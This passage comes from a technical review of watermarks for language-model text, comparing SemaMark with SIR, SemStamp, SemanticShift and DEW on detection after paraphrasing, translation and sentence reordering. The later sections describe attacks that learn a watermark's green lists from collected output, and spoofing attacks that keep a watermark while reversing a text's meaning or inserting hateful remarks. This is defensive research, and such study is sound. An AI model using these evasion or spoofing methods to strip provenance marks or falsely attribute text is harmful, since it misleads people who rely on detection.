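Ren and colleagues matched the lengths of the watermarked and unwatermarked texts before rewriting, not after. If rewriting made the watermarked texts shorter, a higher γ would help the detector separate the groups by length rather than by the watermark. With a very high γ, the detector would rank texts almost entirely by how short they are.

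It is unclear how much rewriting shortened these texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that 600-token passages shrank to about 500 tokens with Dipper and 300 with GPT-3.5, but passages of around 200 tokens seem to have stayed roughly the same length. The only translation that Ren and colleagues print has 55 words, and the original has 56.

Ren and colleagues don't make clear whether they also used γ = 1/3 for LeftHash and SelfHash. Suppose LeftHash's detector used 1/4 and GPT-3.5 shortened the watermarked texts to 180 tokens. Switching to 1/3 would then raise LeftHash's AUC on OPT-2.7B from 0.903 to about 0.92. If the watermarked texts were cut to 150 tokens, the AUC would reach 0.94, the same as SemaMark's. These estimates assume that all the unwatermarked texts have 200 tokens and that scores again follow bell curves.

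A value of 1/3 also looks too high to be just a correction for Q-offset detection, unless common words were on several of the green lists. Even if all 31 shifts were independent, the best shift would average only about 31% green tokens for an unwatermarked 200-token text. Cutting both groups of texts to the same length after rewriting would remove the problem.

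## Later comparisons and attacks (2024 to 2026)

A literature search found no independent rerun of SemaMark and no attack designed against it, though it may have missed a thesis or a small workshop paper. Nearly all the later evidence concerns related watermarks and applies to SemaMark only by inference.

### SemaMark's figures in SemanticShift

One later paper, *SemanticShift* (Li and Tan, 2026), compares its own watermark with SemaMark, LeftHash, SelfHash and EXP-Edit. After rounding, all 38 ROC-AUC figures for the four older methods match those that Ren and colleagues published. A new run on new texts would hardly ever reproduce them so exactly, so Li and Tan almost certainly took the figures from the earlier paper. They tested their own watermark on 1,000 continuations of the first sentence of a news article, a shorter prompt than Ren and colleagues used.

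SemanticShift, which needs no training, measures how each candidate token would change the meaning of the preceding five. It embeds those five tokens with and without the candidate and takes the direction of the difference between the two vectors. Three planes divide the possible directions into eight regions, and a secret key ranks them. The model then draws the next token from the highest-ranked region that contains any of its ten most likely tokens.

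Li and Tan also found evidence that SemaMark's training is necessary. When they sorted ordinary context embeddings into eight regions without training, 94% of the embeddings from one model fell in a single region. If SemaMark's ring were equally uneven, SemaMark would be almost a fixed-list watermark. The differences between embeddings were spread much more evenly, with 9% to 17% in each region.

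After rewriting, SemanticShift has a higher AUC than SemaMark in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.038. Its AUC is lower only after translation on OPT-2.7B, at 0.956 against 0.969. By best-threshold F1, each method scores higher in four of the eight comparisons.

SemanticShift also makes the text much less predictable. It raised perplexity from 11.9 to 18.4 on OPT-1.3B and from 6.3 to 16.4 on Qwen3, while SemaMark added about 1 at most in its authors' tests. A gentler setting, which leaves more of the predictable tokens alone, cut SemanticShift's perplexity on OPT-6.7B from 18.7 to 9.4. Its AUC after GPT-3.5 then fell from 0.950 to 0.915, below SemaMark's 0.938. The two papers measured perplexity on different texts, but SemanticShift seems to owe its lead at least partly to a stronger watermark. (In Li and Tan's perplexity table, "SM" stands for SemStamp, not SemaMark.)

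### SIR and SemStamp

Later studies mostly take their baselines from MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit that includes SIR and SemStamp's successor, k-SemStamp.

SIR, the Semantic Invariant Robust watermark, resembles SemaMark more closely. A separate embedding model embeds the preceding text, and a trained network turns the embedding into a preference score for each token. SIR adds these scores to the logits. It has no ring, sections or seed, so a small change in the context's meaning should change the preferences only slightly. Like SemaMark, it does not use the meaning of the candidate token.

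SemStamp has the model retry each sentence until its embedding falls in an allowed region. Several random planes divide the embedding space into regions, and the region of one sentence determines which are allowed for the next. The detector counts how many sentences fall in an allowed region. k-SemStamp replaces the random planes with clusters of similar sentences.

This method is slow. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues, k-SemStamp took 57 seconds to write a 200-token text, compared with 4 seconds for KGW. At 2% of sentence positions, all 100 attempts failed and it used the last candidate. The method also yields little evidence per text, because a 200-token text has only about eight sentences to count.

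### Testing the effect of meaning

Schäfer and colleagues ran the most informative comparison in June 2026. Llama-3.2-3B continued web texts from C4 for 200 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased the continuations or translated them into German or French. Each figure below is the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a nominal FPR of 1%, averaged over three runs with 500 such texts each. Dual-Embedding Watermarking (DEW) is their own method. MorphMark is a green-list watermark that hashes one preceding token and varies the strength of its bias.

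| Watermark | No rewriting | Paraphrase | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9 | 19.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| MorphMark | 99.8 | 41.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| SIR | 97.4 | 63.1 | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9 | 24.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| DEW (stronger setting) | 99.9 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 29.9 |

SIR beats KGW by 43 points after paraphrasing, but this version of KGW hashes three preceding tokens. In the earlier toy model, a three-token hash keeps its match 24% of the time and LeftHash 49%. MorphMark, which uses a one-token context, also did about twice as well as KGW. SIR would therefore probably lead LeftHash by much less than 43 points.

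SIR also reduced text quality the most. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each watermarked text with an unwatermarked one. It picked the unwatermarked text more often, by 26 percentage points for SIR and 11 for KGW.

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to unrewritten English, because Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds on unwatermarked text from the same model without paraphrasing or translating it. They point out that the real rate could be higher or lower if rewriting also changes the scores of unwatermarked text. When they set the thresholds on human writing instead, the detection rates after paraphrasing were 20.4% for KGW, 73.3% for SIR and 26.5% for k-SemStamp, so the three ranked in the same order.

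The most relevant result for SemaMark comes from modified versions of DEW, which normally uses the meaning of both the context and the candidate token. DEW detected 57.0% of paraphrased texts when the candidate's meaning was scrambled, so that only the context's meaning counted. It detected 20.0% when the candidate's meaning was still scrambled and a hash of the three context tokens replaced the context's meaning. This is good evidence that using the context's meaning can make a watermark more robust to paraphrasing.

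The test doesn't show why SemaMark works, though, because it can't separate the benefit of using meaning from the benefit of just having a steady signal. The random-vector control proposed earlier would distinguish the two.

The version of DEW that uses only context meaning caught 4.3% of the German translations, compared with 43.8% for full DEW at the same strength. SemaMark would probably also do badly on these translations, because translation replaces nearly every token. Its good results after translation came from text that Ren and colleagues had translated back into English.

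### Conflicting results for SIR

Other studies disagree about how much SIR improves on KGW. *PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) each propose a new sentence-level watermark and compare it with older ones. The table shows the percentage of texts detected at 1% FPR, followed by the AUC, after GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts. BookSum contains summaries of book chapters, and NQ (Natural Questions) is a set of questions.

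| Study | Host model | Texts | KGW | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues (PMark) | OPT-1.3B | BookSum | 0.6 / 0.546 | 49.8 / 0.959 |
| Huo and colleagues (PMark) | OPT-1.3B | C4 | 51.4 / 0.950 | 74.2 / 0.977 |
| Huo and colleagues (PMark) | Mistral-7B | BookSum | 35.8 / 0.921 | 41.2 / 0.936 |
| Huo and colleagues (PMark) | Mistral-7B | C4 | 54.2 / 0.956 | 63.4 / 0.964 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | OPT-1.3B | BookSum | 0.0 / 0.464 | 0.0 / 0.329 |
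| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | OPT-1.3B | C4 | 0.2 / 0.465 | 0.0 / 0.449 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | OPT-1.3B | NQ | 0.6 / 0.612 | 0.0 / 0.907 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | Qwen3-1.7B | BookSum | 0.0 / 0.501 | 0.2 / 0.726 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | Qwen3-1.7B | C4 | 0.0 / 0.466 | 2.2 / 0.823 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | Gemma 3 1B | BookSum | 0.0 / 0.583 | 1.2 / 0.863 |
| Li and colleagues (AliMark) | Gemma 3 1B | C4 | 2.8 / 0.771 | 10.6 / 0.864 |

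In the PMark study, SIR leads KGW by 49 points on OPT-1.3B with BookSum, but by only 5 to 23 points elsewhere. The lead is large there because KGW fails almost completely. Even Pegasus, a fairly mild paraphraser, cut KGW's AUC to 0.568, compared with 0.987 on Mistral-7B with the same dataset. Huo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The AliMark results are much worse for both methods. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which Li and colleagues adapted from the PMark study to let GPT-3.5 merge or split sentences. The prompt also instructed GPT-3.5 to avoid the original words. Sentence-level watermarks performed badly in these tests. On OPT-1.3B, PMark detected over 92% of GPT-3.5's rewrites in the PMark study but under 30% in Li and colleagues' tests.

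But the prompt can't explain why SIR's results differ between studies that used other paraphrasers. After Pegasus rewrote C4 texts from OPT-1.3B, SIR caught 91.6% of them in the PMark study but 0.2% in the AliMark study. Results also differ for Dipper with its vocabulary setting at 60. SIR caught 76.4% of texts in Schäfer and colleagues' tests, which included a little reordering, but between 0% and 17% in Li and colleagues' tests, which included none. Text length doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the AliMark texts have 12 sentences and are probably longer than Schäfer and colleagues' 200 tokens.

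Some of SIR's AUC values in the AliMark study are also well below 0.5, such as 0.329. Removing a watermark completely should bring the AUC down only to about 0.5, so some other difference between the model's text and the human text used for comparison must have affected the scores. Even without rewriting, SIR had an AUC of 0.994 on OPT-1.3B with BookSum but caught only 14.6% of texts at 1% FPR, so a few human texts must have scored very high. With 500 human texts, the five highest scores determine the threshold for 1% FPR.

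SIR still has a higher AUC than KGW in all four PMark settings and in five of the seven AliMark settings after GPT-3.5. This supports the idea that using the context's meaning helps, but the benefit varies too much between studies to predict how SemaMark would do on a new model.

### Reordered sentences

Sentence-level watermarks are particularly vulnerable to rewrites that reorder sentences. In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a seed taken from the context can't survive reordering, because the context at detection differs from the one the model used. A seed based on a sentence's position fails for a similar reason. Their watermark, SAMark, instead chooses one allowed region of meanings for each response and requires every sentence to fall within it, wherever the sentence appears.

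After GPT-4.1-mini rewrote BookSum texts from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, avoiding the original words, SAMark detected 88.1% of them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 57.5% for PMark, 39.8% for SemStamp and 34.4% for KGW. But KGW beat the meaning-based SemStamp in eight of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and rewriting method, so basing a watermark on meaning doesn't guarantee better results than hashing tokens.

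The AliMark and SAMark papers both group SemaMark with sentence-level methods that depend on the preceding text, though neither tests it. The criticism applies only partly, because SemaMark uses the previous 15 tokens rather than a whole sentence. Suppose every sentence has 25 tokens, about the average for KGW in Huo and colleagues' SAMark tests, and a rewrite places each one after a different sentence without changing its wording. For the first six tokens of a sentence, the preceding sentence has most of the weight in SemaMark's average. Its share then falls, and from the 16th token onward the window lies entirely within the current sentence.

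With five sections, a text that began at z = 6.5 would still score about 5.3 if only the first six tokens of each sentence got random new sections, and 3.4 if the first 15 did. LeftHash would score about 6.3, because reordering changes the context of only the first token in each sentence. SemaMark is therefore probably more vulnerable to reordering than LeftHash but less vulnerable than SemStamp, where each sentence depends on the whole previous sentence. Q-offset detection wouldn't help, because shifting the seeds can't restore the original neighbours.

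### Learning the green lists

Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, tested SIR and the fixed-list watermark against an attacker who could collect a limited amount of the model's output but had neither the key nor access to the model's internals. Learning from this output which tokens the watermark favoured made paraphrasing much more effective at evading detection. SIR was vulnerable even though its token preferences depend on context.

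Schäfer and colleagues also tested DEW against a different attack, which Jovanović, Staab and Vechev designed in 2024 to produce fake watermarked text. The attacker had 2,000 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each and the same base model. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 2.5% of the fakes and 97.0% of genuine watermarked texts. This result is encouraging, but they didn't run the attack on an easier target to confirm that it worked in their setup. They also note that an attack tailored to DEW might do better.

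No published test shows how SemaMark would fare, but its few sections probably make it easier to learn than DEW. Under the earlier assumptions for five lists, a word that normally appears once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 16 times in 400,000 tokens, the amount used in the DEW test, if it were on no green list, 35 times if it were on one and 55 times if it were on two. Chance variation is only about four to seven occurrences, so an outsider could sort many such words fairly reliably. The differences would be less clear in real text, because the model often strongly prefers one word and topics affect how often words appear.

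### Spoofing by changing the meaning

An attacker can also keep the watermark and change what the text says. An, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this attack in *Defending LLM Watermarking against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*. The attacker edits a watermarked text and doesn't need the key. Reversing the text's sentiment or inserting hateful remarks can leave enough of the watermark for the detector to attribute the result to the model's owner. An and colleagues propose a watermark whose green lists depend on the meaning of the whole text, using a network trained to ignore paraphrases but react to distortions of meaning.

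SemaMark probably has no such protection. A single word makes up at most a tenth of its average, so adding "not" would usually leave the section unchanged. The network is also never trained to separate a sentence from its opposite.

LeftHash has the same weakness. If changing five words reverses the meaning of a 200-token text with 90 green tokens, LeftHash loses its match at up to ten positions. The text then has about two fewer green tokens, and z falls only from 6.5 to 6.2. SemaMark should keep about as much of its signal, unless the edits move many passages into new sections. Making those sections more sensitive to small changes in meaning would help against spoofing but could weaken the watermark's resistance to ordinary paraphrasing.
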